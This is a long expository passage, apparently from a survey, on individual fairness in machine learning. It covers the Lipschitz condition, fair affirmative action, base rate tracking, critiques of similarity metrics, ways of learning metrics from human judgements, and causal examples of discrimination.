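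A lender hostile to S can exploit this arrangement, even though it may seem fair because the people who see the better loan are better able to repay. The lender can replace the worse offer with a message designed to drive customers away, losing 90 per cent of S and only 10 per cent of T. This satisfies the Lipschitz condition because everyone in the low-credit cluster gets the same message.

Adding statistical parity as a constraint stops this, but it forces the lender to ignore credit entirely. Let p be the chance of the better offer in the low-credit cluster and q the chance in the high-credit cluster. The rates are 0.9p + 0.1q for S and 0.1p + 0.9q for T, so the gap is 0.8(q − p), and parity requires p = q.

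### Fair affirmative action

Dwork and colleagues propose a compromise, a three-step procedure they call fair affirmative action. It requires parity between groups S and T and keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group, but relaxes the condition between them. One reason they give is that comparisons between members of S and members of T may be less reliable than comparisons within either group.

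1. Transport S onto T. Give each person x in S a probability distribution μ_x over stand-ins from T. Taken together, the members of S must spread evenly over T, up to a small allowance ε, and similar members of S must have similar distributions. Among all such plans, choose the one with the smallest average distance between people and their stand-ins.
2. Solve the vendor's linear program for T alone. The vendor's loss from giving outcome a to a person y in T becomes L(y, a) + Σ μ_x(y) L(x, a), summed over x in S, so that it also counts the members of S who may be treated as y.
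3. Compose the two. Each member of S draws a stand-in and receives whatever treatment the stand-in would receive.

In the two-cluster example, an even spread over T requires 10 per cent of S to get low-credit stand-ins and 90 per cent to get high-credit ones. The plan with the smallest average distance gives all ten high-credit members of S high-credit stand-ins, at distance zero. Each low-credit member of S gets a low-credit stand-in with probability 1/9 and a high-credit one with probability 8/9. The average distance is 0.9 × 8/9, or 0.8.

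Suppose the lender gains 1 by offering the better loan to someone with high credit and loses c by offering it to someone with low credit. Offering it to high-credit members of T now results in 820 profitable offers and, on average, 80 unprofitable ones, so the lender will do so if c is below 10.25. The better loan then goes to 90 per cent of T and, on average, 90 per cent of S.

The Lipschitz condition is violated in comparisons between groups. A low-credit member of S has an 8/9 chance of the better loan and a low-credit member of T has no chance, though the metric puts them at distance zero. Dwork and colleagues proved that the worst violation for each member of S, averaged over S, is at most the transport cost. Here both are 0.8.

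Imposing parity and dropping the constraints between S and T would be simpler, but it would let a lender show the better loan to the 90 low-credit members of S and withhold it from the ten with high credit. That gives S the required 90 per cent rate and breaks no constraint inside S, because the two clusters are at distance 1. It could also become a self-fulfilling prophecy, if poor repayment by the low-credit borrowers were used to justify denying loans to S later. Minimizing the transport distance prevents this in the example, because the ten strongest members of S always get strong stand-ins.

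Dwork and colleagues suggest another option, which is to replace d with a metric d′ that stays as close as possible to d while making the earthmover distance between S and T small. The Lipschitz condition under d′ then implies near-parity on its own. They connect this to one philosophy of affirmative action, which holds that the original metric does not reflect potential left undeveloped by unequal access to resources. On that view, the strongest members of S are similar to the strongest members of T, whatever their recorded scores. Some college admissions offices do something like this when they add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students.

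Adding points works well when the scores are detailed. If credit scores in S are spread evenly from 500 to 600 and those in T from 600 to 700, adding 100 points to every score in S reduces the earthmover distance between S and T to zero and leaves all distances within S unchanged.

With only two clusters, there is no good way to adjust the metric. Because 90 per cent of S are indistinguishable from one another, only two adjustments bring the earthmover distance to zero. One puts everybody at distance zero, and the other absurdly matches low-credit members of S with high-credit members of T, and high-credit members of S with low-credit members of T. A small earthmover distance is therefore not enough to make an adjusted metric reasonable.

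### Base rate tracking

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, argues that the principle behind the Lipschitz condition works better when applied directly to groups. A group's base rate is the proportion of its members who have the trait an algorithm is meant to predict, such as repaying a loan. Base rate tracking requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates.

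Half of this requirement is that the groups' scores differ by no more than their base rates. This is a Lipschitz condition applied to groups instead of individuals, with the difference in base rates as the distance between them. The other half is that the scores differ by no less. Dwork and colleagues have no such rule for individuals, but Eva considers it equally well motivated. If women reoffend much less often than men, for example, it would be unfair to predict similar rates for both.

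Suppose that 50 per cent of the low-credit borrowers and 90 per cent of the high-credit borrowers in the two-cluster example would repay. The base rates are then 54 per cent in S and 86 per cent in T. The Lipschitz condition would allow scores of 0 for one cluster and 1 for the other, which gives a gap of 0.8 between the groups' average scores. Base rate tracking requires a gap of 0.32, so it rules out both that gap and equal averages. A lender could still favour S when using the scores to make decisions.

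Eva mainly argues that nobody has a principled way to set distances between individuals, whereas base rates provide a natural distance between groups. He also examines six discriminatory practices that Dwork and colleagues wanted to prevent, and finds base rate tracking about as good as the Lipschitz condition at detecting four of them: explicit discrimination, redundant encoding, redlining and the refusal of business from areas where S is over-represented.

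Eva concedes that the criterion does less well on self-fulfilling prophecies, because swapping the scores of a strong and a weak applicant from the same group leaves the group's average unchanged. It has the same weakness with "reverse tokenism", in which a bank rejects one excellent applicant from outside S so that it can point to that person when members of S complain. Eva answers that other group criteria, such as equal false positive rates, would usually catch these cases. He concludes that group criteria are at least as good as individual fairness at diagnosing bias, and are currently the more promising tool.

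Group statistics can miss unfair treatment of individuals within a group. Suppose two women will both repay their loans. One has an excellent credit history and a score of 0.95, and the other has a poor history and a score of 0.4. If the lender swaps their scores, the number of women with each combination of score and eventual outcome stays the same. Base rates, average scores, error rates and calibration are calculated from those numbers, so they don't change either. The woman with the excellent history has good reason to complain, but only a comparison of individuals can support her complaint.

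Base rate tracking also requires someone to choose the groups. Stewart (2024), in *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*, proved that if some people have the trait and others lack it, an algorithm satisfies base rate tracking for every possible division of the population only if all its predictions are perfect. One such division puts each person in their own group, and base rate tracking then requires score minus actual outcome (1 or 0) to be the same for everyone. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, this difference cannot be positive for someone whose outcome is 1 or negative for someone whose outcome is 0, so it must be zero. Real algorithms make mistakes, so they can satisfy base rate tracking only for selected groups.

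### Whether individual and group fairness conflict

Many researchers regard individual and group fairness as competing goals. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, review the field and describe the two as often mathematically incompatible. In their example, a model's predictions differ between groups. Adjusting the predictions to achieve parity requires treating the groups differently, so at least two people with the same original prediction end up with different ones. If similarity is measured by the original prediction, those two people are at distance zero, so the Lipschitz condition fails for any constant.

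The review relies partly on a theorem of Xu and Strohmer about the adjustment that achieves parity with the smallest average squared change to the predictions. They proved, under mild assumptions, that this adjustment violates the Lipschitz condition unless the original predictions already satisfied parity. In their example, a college predicts students' grade averages, then takes the man and the woman at each percentile of their respective groups and replaces both predictions with the midpoint between them.

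Suppose the college has equal numbers of men and women, and men's predictions are 0.2 higher than women's at every percentile. The adjustment lowers every man's prediction by 0.1 and raises every woman's by 0.1. A man and a woman who both started at 3.0 finish at 2.9 and 3.1. The adjustment still satisfies the looser two-threshold definition for some thresholds, because students who started less than 0.1 apart always finish less than 0.3 apart.

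The result depends on a metric that ignores sex. If the college decides that a woman predicted to get 3.0 is comparable to a man predicted to get 3.2, the adjustment treats them identically, since both finish at 3.1. Xu and Strohmer call this relative similarity, because it compares people by their position within their own group. The theorem also uses a strong form of parity, in which the whole distribution of predictions must match. Equal approval rates are easier to achieve, as in the example of the borrowers with equal average scores.

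Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the real disagreement is about why groups differ. Suppose a college believes that discrimination costs applicants from one group an average of 100 points on the SAT, an American admissions test. It could impose statistical parity, or it could use a metric that treats a score of 1500 from that group as equivalent to 1600 from the other. If it believes instead that the gap reflects free choices, it could compare raw scores, or require equal calibration, meaning that a given prediction is equally reliable in each group. Binns pairs the measures as follows:

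| Assumed cause of the disparity | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Unadjusted metric | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Metric adjusted for group | Statistical parity |

Measures from different rows conflict when combined. For example, an unadjusted metric conflicts with statistical parity because the two rest on opposite assumptions about the disparity. Binns also rejects the idea that individual fairness treats each person as unique, since everyone with the same features still gets the same result.

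The earthmover theorem supports Binns on the bottom row, since the Lipschitz condition implies parity under a suitably adjusted metric. But agreeing on the cause of a disparity does not settle every individual comparison. A 100-point adjustment based on a group average gives the same boost to an applicant whose parents paid for private tutoring as to one who worked nights. Most disparities probably also have mixed causes, and Binns accepts that decision-makers will struggle to agree on how much each contributes.

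Most researchers who want both kinds of fairness treat them as a trade-off. The most common method in the review by Benítez-Peña and colleagues trains a model to minimize prediction error plus two weighted penalties, one for differences between groups and one for inconsistent treatment of similar people. The reviewers found little guidance on setting the weights. They also found that researchers tested most methods on a few standard datasets, and that only 56 per cent of the methods had public code. They mention Binns's position as a dissenting view, but they define similarity by people's recorded features other than the protected attribute. The trade-off they describe is therefore mainly between parity and an unadjusted metric, which Binns would expect to conflict.

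## Choosing the similarity metric

The Lipschitz condition's guarantees depend on distances that somebody has to supply. Dwork and colleagues wanted the metric to express ground truth, meaning how similar two people really are for the task. Where nobody knows the truth, they would settle for the best approximation society can agree on. Following the political philosopher John Rawls, they assumed that the metric would be public and that people would debate and keep refining it.

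Dwork and colleagues also pointed out that many institutions already use metrics without calling them that. A lender that relies on credit scores treats two borrowers with the same score as interchangeable, and an advertiser may decide that certain shoppers in one postcode resemble some in another. They wanted such metrics published. They also mentioned a possible starting point for a new metric: AALIM, a system that helps cardiologists by finding earlier patients who resemble the current one. They conceded that it did not yet provide the distances they needed.

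*Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with a company that has two jobs to fill and three eligible applicants. The first has a bachelor's degree and the second a master's, each with one year of relevant experience. Suppose the third has a bachelor's degree and five years of experience. To choose a metric, the company must decide whether the first applicant is closer to the second or to the third, and by how much.

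The same survey uses a simple formula for hiring. It divides the difference in education between two applicants by the largest such difference in the dataset, does the same for experience, and averages the two results. If a bachelor's degree counts as level 1 and a master's as level 2, the largest differences here are one level and four years, so the first applicant is at distance 0.5 from each of the others. The formula treats one level of education as equal to four years of work only because those are the largest differences among these three people.

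Suppose a fourth person applies, with a bachelor's degree and 21 years of experience. The largest difference in experience rises to 20 years, so the distance between the applicants with one and five years drops from 0.5 to 0.1. Under total variation, the largest gap allowed between those two applicants' chances of a job falls from 50 percentage points to 10, although neither applicant has changed. A fixed scale would prevent this, but somebody would still have to decide how many years of work equal a degree, and the right answer is probably different for a surgeon and a salesperson.

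Even a crude metric can expose unfairness that group statistics miss. Makhlouf and colleagues invented a sample of six job applicants in which a company hires one of three women and one of three men, so statistical parity holds. But one man and one woman with the same education and experience have scores of 0.2 and 0.9. The metric puts them at distance zero, so the Lipschitz condition requires their scores to be equal.

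### Fleisher's objections

Fleisher argues that similarity metrics are a problem in principle as well as in practice. Besides the college that rejects everybody, described earlier, he considers a tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending and satisfies the Lipschitz condition. Adding the same large amount to every score leaves the differences between defendants unchanged, so the tool still satisfies the condition, yet everyone now looks more dangerous for no reason. Similar treatment is therefore at most a necessary condition for fairness. A better metric would not help, because adding a constant to every score preserves the condition under any metric.

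Another objection is that many methods for obtaining a metric rely on human judges, who may share a prejudice. Averaging many judgments, which proponents expect to cancel out mistakes, reduces only random errors. Suppose each judge estimates the distance between a Black applicant and an equally qualified white one with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.2, and also overestimates it by 0.1 because of an unconscious prejudice. Averaging 100 independent judges reduces the random error to 0.02 but leaves the 0.1 overestimate. A classifier could then give the two applicants chances 10 percentage points apart and still satisfy the Lipschitz condition.

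Fleisher cites decades of psychological research on implicit bias and notes that explicit prejudice would do the same damage if judges concealed it. He considers human judgement unavoidable in ethics, but recommends checking any learned metric against group statistics, which can reveal a bias that is hard to notice in a single comparison.

Fleisher also argues that a metric presupposes moral judgements, and compares two universities to show this. One trains an admissions system on past decisions that favoured white applicants. The system predicts success accurately, because racism at the university holds Black students back. The other trains its system on past decisions that added points to Black applicants' SAT scores, partly because those applicants had less access to test preparation. Someone could write a metric for either system under which it satisfies the Lipschitz condition. Preferring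 the second university's use of race to the first's requires a moral judgement, which the designer has to make before writing the metric.

On this view, individual fairness is a circular definition of fairness, because one must already know what is fair to know who is similar. Philosophers have long made the same objection to the principle that like cases should be treated alike. Fleisher adds that a metric built for another purpose may be unsuitable, and he doubts that AALIM's measure of similarity between patients includes the necessary moral judgements.

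Fleisher's last objection is that some values have no common scale. Bridget and Claire are applying to a university with the same grades and SAT score of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions, and the admissions committee cannot decide between them. Claire then retakes the test and scores 1320. The committee still cannot decide, although it would clearly prefer Claire with 1320 to Claire with 1300. If the two applicants had been exactly equal in merit, the extra 20 points would have broken the tie, so he concludes that some of the values involved are incommensurable.

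He then takes the committee's indecision to mean that the distance between Bridget and Claire is about zero, both before and after the retake. But Claire with 1320 must be some distance from Claire with 1300, since the higher score is clearly preferable. By the triangle inequality, that distance should also be about zero, so no metric can represent the committee's views.

The weak step here is inferring a distance of zero from the committee's indecision. A committee may find a volunteer and a prizewinning scientist hard to rank precisely because they are so different. If Bridget is 0.3 away from Claire with either score, and the two versions of Claire are 0.02 apart, the triangle inequality holds. But a classifier could then favour Bridget or Claire by 30 percentage points, although the committee sees no reason to prefer either.

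Dwork and colleagues' basic definition allows distances that violate the triangle inequality, but dropping that requirement does not help. If Bridget is at distance zero from both versions of Claire, the classifier must give each version the same chance as Bridget. The two versions then have the same chance despite their different scores, whatever distance the designer puts between them. Fleisher suggests replacing distances with a partial ranking of who is similar to whom, but acknowledges that a ranking would constrain decisions less.

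Fleisher also considers a defence of individual fairness on which a metric records moral judgements that people have already made and helps to apply them consistently. For example, if a regulator decides to adjust one group's SAT scores, the metric extends that decision to every pair of applicants, and classifiers that depart from it violate the Lipschitz condition. If the metric is public, critics can also challenge the decision itself. Fleisher finds this defence promising for tasks where a coherent metric exists. It gives up the claim that individual fairness defines fairness, but the original framework loses little, since Dwork and colleagues described their methods as agnostic about whether the metric is correct.

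### Gerrymandering individual fairness

Dwork and colleagues introduced the Lipschitz condition partly because a decision-maker can satisfy statistical parity while mistreating people within a group. Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, proves that, conversely, a decision-maker can alter a classifier so that it still satisfies the Lipschitz condition but lowers one group's average score more than another's.

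The proof starts with a classifier that scores each person and already satisfies the condition. Suppose that group A's density is at least as high as group B's throughout a range of scores from t to t′, and that equal proportions of the two groups score above t′. A new classifier gives everyone in the range a score of t, lowers every score above the range by t′ − t, and leaves the scores below it unchanged. No two people's scores move farther apart, so the condition still holds under the same metric. But group A's average falls by at least as much as group B's, and by more if A's density is higher over part of the range.

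Suppose the range runs from 0.4 to 0.5, and the two groups are distributed as follows.

| Original score | Group A | Group B | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 30% | 30% | −0.1 |
| Exactly 0.5 | 60% | 20% | −0.1 |
| Below 0.4 | 10% | 50% | none |

Group A's average falls by 0.09 and group B's by 0.05. If the averages were equal before, they now differ by 0.04.

Räz also describes a fold, which reverses the order of the scores within the range. Someone who scored 0.5 drops to 0.3, someone who scored 0.4 stays there, and everyone above the range drops by 0.2. The Lipschitz condition still holds, but the gap doubles to 0.08, and some people now rank below others who used to score lower. A hostile decision-maker could use this reversal to set up the kind of self-fulfilling prophecy described earlier.

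These manipulations work only if the groups have different score distributions, and they usually harm some members of the other group as well. The earthmover distance still caps the total gap, and a test for statistical parity would reveal the change in the averages. Räz thinks the first manipulation could also happen innocently, for instance when somebody normalizes scores, and a check on the order of the scores would not detect it.

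Choosing a convenient metric is even easier. Suppose each person's record includes something unique, such as a fingerprint or a DNA sequence, and the metric puts any two different people at distance 1. If the distance between outcomes never exceeds 1, as with total variation, every classifier satisfies the Lipschitz condition. A less extreme metric that gives heavy weight to individual peculiarities has a similar effect. Räz therefore recommends combining individual fairness with group criteria and, in some contexts, also requiring that a classifier preserve the order of people's scores.

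### Asking people who is similar

Despite these objections, several researchers have tried to obtain metrics from human judgements. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, assumes an arbiter, a fair-minded person with no explicit biases who knows the task well enough to judge who is similar to whom. The arbiter answers numerical questions, such as how far a is from b, and comparative questions, such as whether a is closer to b or to c, but does not have to explain her answers. Ilvento expects the comparative questions to be much easier, since few people are used to assigning consistent numbers to similarity.

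Her method relies on the fact that underestimating a distance is safe. A classifier that satisfies the Lipschitz condition with distances that are too small also satisfies it with the true ones. She calls a function that never overestimates the true distance, except by a small allowance α, an α-submetric. The simplest way to get one is to pick a representative person r and use

D_r(x, y) = |D(r, x) − D(r, y)|,

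where D is the arbiter's own metric. By the triangle inequality, D_r(x, y) is never greater than D(x, y). If x is 0.2 from the representative and y is 0.7 from the representative, then x and y must be at least 0.5 apart.

For a pool of 1,000 applicants, the procedure is as follows.

1. Choose a representative, and sort the other applicants by their distance from that person. This needs only comparative questions, roughly 10,000 of them.
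2. Ask for the numerical distance from the representative to the nearest and to the farthest person on the list.
3. If those distances differ by more than α, split the list in half and repeat step 2 for each half. Otherwise, give everyone on the list the same distance from the representative.

The number of numerical questions grows in proportion to the larger of 1/α and the logarithm of the number of applicants. This is far fewer than one question per pair.

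A submetric built from a single representative can underestimate distances. Two applicants who are each 0.3 from the representative might be identical or as much as 0.6 apart, but the submetric puts them at distance zero either way. A lender using it would have to treat them alike even if the arbiter considered them very different. Ilvento therefore combines several representatives and takes the largest estimate for each pair. If x has a representative within distance γ, the combined estimate for any pair that includes x is too low by at most 2γ. Randomly chosen representatives will be that close to many people if the population is tightly packed.

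Ilvento extends the metric to people the arbiter has never seen by assuming that an algorithm can learn to predict whether a new person lies within a given distance of a representative. Her main results also assume that all arbiters agree, never change their minds and give consistent answers. A relaxed version allows limited numerical errors and lets the arbiter call a comparison too close to decide. None of this addresses Fleisher's worry about implicit bias, because an arbiter who consistently overestimates the distance between Black and white applicants satisfies all these assumptions.

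Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, use only comparative questions and allow random mistakes. In return, they assume that the metric has a particular form, called a Mahalanobis distance:

d(x, y) = √[(x − y)ᵀ K (x − y)].

Here x and y are lists of numerical features, and learning the metric means learning the matrix K, which sets how much each feature and each pair of features contributes to the distance. If K is diagonal, the metric is straight-line distance with a separate weight for each feature.

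They also assume that experts make more mistakes when a comparison is close. If an expert has to say whether i is closer to j or to k, the probability of answering k is

exp(d²(i, j)) / [exp(d²(i, j)) + exp(d²(i, k))].

The expert picks the closer of the two candidates 73 per cent of the time when their squared distances are 1 and 2, and 95 per cent of the time when they are 1 and 4. The algorithm first estimates K from the pattern of answers, then improves the estimate step by step until the answers are as probable as possible. Olson and colleagues proved that, under certain statistical assumptions, the error shrinks towards zero as the numbers of people and steps increase.

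They generated a random matrix K, simulated experts' answers from it and tried to recover K from those answers. The estimates converged quickly on both artificial and real data, including records of credit card defaults. They then trained neural networks to be fair under the estimated metric, and found that a standard measure of fairness changed by less than 1 per cent when they recalculated it with the true metric.

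The experiments show that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but the experts were simulated. They answered at least 400,000 questions about each artificial dataset of 120 people, far more than a real panel could manage. The error model also assumes that experts' mistakes are random departures from a true metric. If experts share a prejudice, their answers still fit the model, and the algorithm recovers a prejudiced metric.

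### Learning from limited feedback

Kim and colleagues make no assumption about the form of the metric. They suppose that a panel of experts estimates the distance for a random sample of pairs, and that these estimates may be noisy but are right on average. A sample cannot guarantee fairness to every individual, because an arbitrary metric could take any value on the pairs outside it. They therefore use the weaker condition mentioned earlier, which they call metric multifairness. For each set of pairs in a large collection C, the average difference in predictions may exceed the average distance by at most a small allowance τ.

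The strength of this guarantee depends on which sets C contains. Suppose two racial groups have very different average credit scores, and the only set in C contains every pair with one member from each group. The average distance is then large, so a lender could favour even the unqualified members of one group over the qualified members of the other. Kim and colleagues therefore want C to contain many finer sets, such as all those definable by a short list of yes-or-no features. If one of these sets pairs the qualified members of the two groups, the condition requires the lender to treat most of them similarly.

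If the average distance between pairs in a set is 0.02 and τ is 0.03, the average difference in predictions is at most 0.05, so at most a quarter of the pairs can differ by more than 0.2. Nobody needs to know in advance which sets contain similar people, as long as those sets are in C.

The number of pairs that the experts must judge grows with the logarithm of the number of sets, so squaring the number of sets, from a thousand to a million, only about doubles the sample. The total can still be large. With a million sets, each containing at least 5 per cent of the pairs, τ = 0.1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the formula gives about 34,000 judged pairs, ignoring constant factors. There is also a proof that no method can do much better in general, since with fewer random pairs an algorithm must either break the guarantee or make nearly useless predictions.

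Other methods rely on people's judgments about decisions instead of distances. Gillen and colleagues (2018), in *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, study a decision-maker who chooses among a new set of candidates every day and learns from an arbiter who points out unfair decisions. The arbiter may recognize unfairness without being able to quantify it. Kim and colleagues point out that this method assumes the hidden metric is a Mahalanobis distance and compares candidates only with others from the same day. It therefore doesn't protect someone who applies on Tuesday from being treated differently from a nearly identical person who applied on Monday.

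Jung and colleagues (2019) train a classifier without learning a metric. According to Olson and colleagues, Jung's team asks arbiters whether one person should be treated better than another and trains the classifier on their answers.

### Removing a sensitive direction

Mukherjee and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, also learn Mahalanobis distances, but without asking which of two people is closer to a third. According to Fleisher, the data their methods accept include human feedback, hand-picked groups of similar people, and invented examples that deserve the same treatment as real ones. One method fits the matrix K to pairs that people have labelled as comparable or not comparable. The other uses groups of comparable people to find a sensitive subspace, the directions in which people differ for reasons that should not count, and removes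 those directions from the metric.

For example, an employer might record each applicant's years of unbroken employment and the number of assertive phrases in their cover letter. A panel pairs men with women it considers equally suitable. Suppose that in every pair the man has more of both, by three years for every four phrases. The sensitive direction is then (0.6, 0.8), and the metric counts only differences along the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6). A woman with five years and two phrases is at distance zero from a man with eight years and six phrases, because 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0. She is at distance 2.4 from a man with eight years and two phrases.

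The panel only has to supply examples of people who should count as equal, which is easier than putting numbers on similarity. However, removing a direction affects every comparison, not just those between men and women. If sex is not one of the features, two men who differ by three years and four phrases are also at distance zero, even if the longer employment record makes one of them better at the job. The metric also depends on the panel's examples. If the panel regards only highly qualified men and average women as comparable, the metric will ignore a difference in qualifications.

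### Studies with human participants

*Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on how people judge similarity. The data came from COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. Ten annotators decided whether a risk assessment system should treat the two defendants in a pair similarly. They judged 500 pairs of African-American defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants, from cards showing age, sex, criminal history and the current charge.

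Agreement among the annotators was moderate. Fleiss' kappa, a measure that is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.549 for the African-American pairs and 0.512 for the white pairs. If the two answers were equally common, a kappa of 0.549 would mean that two annotators chosen at random agreed on about 77 per cent of pairs, which is short of the full agreement that Ilvento assumes among arbiters. Shah took the majority answer for each pair and fitted a separate Mahalanobis distance for each population.

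Ten annotators are also few for this kind of research. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) notes that such experiments typically need hundreds of participants to reach statistical significance, and that online studies at a leading human–computer interaction conference averaged 224.

In a second study, Shah measured how large a difference in risk scores people would accept between defendants who were similar under the fitted metric. Thirty Black and thirty white respondents each judged 200 pairs. For each respondent, Shah estimated the gap in scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which the person would accept half the pairs. The median gap was 0.039 for Black respondents and 0.063 for white respondents.

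The evidence is too weak to read this as a racial difference in attitudes to fairness. On a second, stricter measure of tolerance, the confidence interval for the difference between the medians included zero. The two panels also judged different defendants, since each saw pairs from the corresponding population. Differences within each panel were larger than the difference between them. On the stricter measure, the middle half of Black respondents ranged from 0.02 to 0.10 and that of white respondents from 0.035 to 0.178. A regulator setting a single tolerance would have to overrule many people in either panel.

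The cards did not show race, and every pair came from a single population, so these studies could not show whether people think race itself should affect similarity. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) proposes testing this by building two similarity functions, one that includes race and one that leaves it out. Researchers would show people pairs of defendants who received different predictions despite a high similarity rating from one of the functions, and ask whether the difference is fair. If a function is good, people should usually call such differences unfair. If the function that includes race does significantly worse than the other, the researchers would leave race out. The test relies on the participants' moral judgement instead of a designer's, so Fleisher's concern about shared bias applies to it directly.

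Shah also trained classifiers with different tolerances and checked them all against the tolerances from the study. This part used somewhat different features, so the distances no longer had quite the meaning the annotators had given them. The Brier loss in the table is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

| Classifier | Similar pairs that exceed the tolerance | Accuracy | Brier loss |
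|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with a tolerance of 0.10 | 22.1% | 68.1% | 0.211 |
| Trained with the respondents' tolerances | 3.4% | 67.2% | 0.218 |
| Trained with a tolerance of 0.10, then compressed | 0.0% | 68.1% | 0.244 |

The compression in the last row moves every score nine tenths of the way towards 0.5, so that 0.9 becomes 0.54 and 0.1 becomes 0.46. Every defendant stays on the same side of 0.5, so a court using that threshold would make the same decisions as before. The violations disappear only because the scores are now too close together to exceed anyone's tolerance. A regulator who tested only the scores would approve this classifier, even though it still separates the same pairs of similar defendants.

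Dwork and colleagues expected society to keep revising the metric, and Shah calculates how much a revision can change people's scores. Suppose four people have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the existing rule allows neighbours to differ by at most 1/3. A new rule limits the difference to 1/6 between the first two people and between the last two. Moving each score by 1/12 is enough to satisfy the new rule alone, but it widens the gap between the middle two people to 1/2, which breaks the old rule. Satisfying both rules requires moving at least one score by 1/6 or more.

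A company must make larger changes to its scores when the new rule is uncertain. If the regulator might instead decide that the middle two people may differ by at most 1/6, a company that wants to be ready for either decision must change some scores by 1/4, three times as much as either rule alone would require. Shah proved that, for a pool of n people, preparing for every possible rule can require changes up to n − 1 times as large as those needed after waiting to learn which rule applies.

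## From observed similarity to counterfactual comparison

Two people can have the same record for different reasons, but the metrics described so far compare only records. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) argues that a company can therefore discriminate and still satisfy the Lipschitz condition, or violate the condition without discriminating.

### Two companies and one metric

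The main example has two companies, A and B. Each gives job candidates an aptitude test and later an overall hiring score. For both companies, the metric ignores sex and is |z − z′|, the absolute difference between two candidates' test results.

Let S be 0 for one sex and 1 for the other, Z the test result and Y the hiring score. H is a hidden factor related to age, and in this artificial population H always equals S. P is how much the candidate prepared for the interview day, and U_Z and U_Y are random influences. P, U_Z and U_Y each average zero.

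Company A: Z = U_Z, Y = S − H + Z + U_Y

Company B: Z = H + P, Y = P + U_Y

Company A discriminates directly, because its hiring score includes a point for S = 1. The direct effect of sex, meaning the change in the score if sex changed and everything else stayed the same, is 1. But the company also deducts a point for H, and S and H always coincide, so the two points cancel. Candidates with a test result of z get an average hiring score of z whatever their sex, so the company passes.

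Company B rewards preparation and ignores sex, so the direct effect is 0. But the age factor adds a point to the test results of candidates with S = 1. At any test result, those candidates have prepared one point less than the others, so their average hiring score is one point lower. The metric puts candidates with the same test result at distance zero, so the company fails.

| | Company A | Company B |
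|---|---|---|
| Average hiring score when S = 0 and Z = 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average hiring score when S = 1 and Z = 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Lipschitz condition | satisfied | violated |
| Direct effect of sex | 1 | 0 |

Company B satisfies the Lipschitz condition under the metric |(z − s) − (z′ − s′)|, which removes the age factor from the test results. A defender of the condition can reasonably answer that the company only needs a better metric, but finding that metric requires knowing why the test results differ.

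Company A is a harder case because its records look exactly like those of a company that scores people on the test alone, so no metric computed from sex and test results can reveal the discrimination. But the discrimination would change the result only for a candidate whose sex and age factor differ, and the example contains no such candidate.

### Effects that cancel

Plečko and Bareinboim's example of a firm hiring accountants has no direct discrimination at all. S is now 1 for women and 0 for men, and H is a hidden historical factor that again equals S. Z is age and W is the score on an accountancy test, both on arbitrary scales:

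Z = −H + U_Z

W = S + Z + U_W

chance of a job offer = e^W / (1 + e^W)

U_Z and U_W are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Older candidates do better on the test, and women score one point higher than men of the same age. But women tend to leave the profession earlier, so the female candidates are one unit younger on average, which lowers their scores by one point and cancels their advantage. Men and women therefore have the same distribution of scores, and about 72 per cent of each group get an offer.

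Suppose a regulator adopts the metric |w − w′|. An extra point on the test never raises the chance of an offer by more than 25 percentage points, so the firm satisfies the Lipschitz condition. The earthmover distance between men and women is zero, so statistical parity holds too.

The equal rates result from two effects that cancel out. The indirect effect of sex operates through the test. If the male candidates had been women of the same age, their average chance of an offer would have been about 87 per cent. The other effect is spurious, meaning that it comes from an association that sex does not cause. The hidden factor makes the female candidates younger, which lowers their chances by the same amount. Plečko and Bareinboim put each effect at 14 percentage points, though their printed equations give about 15.

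Whether this is fair may depend on why women leave early. Plečko and Bareinboim suggest that the cancellation might be acceptable if women willingly move to another profession, but could reasonably count as unfair if adverse conditions drive them out. The ages, test scores and job offers would be the same in both cases.

Adding age to the metric creates a different problem. If the distance between two candidates is the sum of their differences in age and test score, the earthmover distance between men and women is zero only when age and test score have the same joint distribution in both groups. Requiring zero distance as well as the Lipschitz condition would make sex independent of every feature and of the outcome. These requirements would not allow for business necessity, an employer's legal defence that the job requires a particular feature.

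### When a metric that ignores sex is enough

Plečko and Bareinboim also prove a positive result. It relies on what they call the standard fairness model, a template that sorts the variables into four kinds:

- the protected attribute;
- confounders, which are associated with the attribute but not caused by it, such as age;
- mediators, which the attribute affects, such as the accountancy test;
- the outcome.

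The template allows hidden common causes of the attribute and the confounders, but no hidden common cause of the outcome and any other variable. Under this assumption, a decision-maker who satisfies the Lipschitz condition with a metric that ignores the protected attribute cannot discriminate directly.

A man and a woman with the same confounders and mediators are at distance zero, so they have the same chance of a good outcome. Since nothing hidden affects both the outcome and the other variables, comparing these two people gives the same answer as changing one person's sex and holding the rest of the record fixed. The direct effect of sex is therefore zero.

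Both companies break the assumption. In company A, the age factor is a hidden common cause of sex and the hiring score. In company B, preparation is a hidden common cause of the test result and the hiring score. An auditor who relies on the Lipschitz condition therefore needs to know something about causes, even to rule out the simplest kind of discrimination. The result also does not cover indirect effects. If discrimination at school has lowered women's test results, an employer who uses only those results still satisfies the condition.

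### The definition of counterfactual fairness

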